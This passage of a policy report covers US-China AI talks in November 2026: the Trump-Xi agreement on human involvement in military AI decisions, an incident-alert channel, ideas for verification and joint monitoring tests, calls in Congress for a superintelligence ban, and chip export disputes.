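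Bessent described its agenda on 10 November. The two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

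Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

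These steps are easy to accept because neither country has to give up a lead or admit inspectors. A warning about an accident helps both sides, whoever is ahead. The promise about military decisions sets no limit on what either country may develop. It would also be extremely hard to verify, since an outsider would need to see how commanders use their software in a crisis.

The dialogue could still help the two countries prepare for a treaty. IFP wants American officials to use it to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. If technicians from both countries tested monitoring equipment together, they could learn what it detects and what sensitive information it reveals before their governments had to decide on limits. None of the reports from Shenzhen mentions such tests.

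Pressure for more is growing in the United States. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of three people who proposed mutual sabotage as a deterrent, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. A ban in one country would not restrain its rivals, but it might make a treaty offer to them more credible.

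Meanwhile, the contest over chips has intensified. Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology only days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He is bargaining as if the United States were clearly favoured to win, although China's best public models have been only months behind America's.
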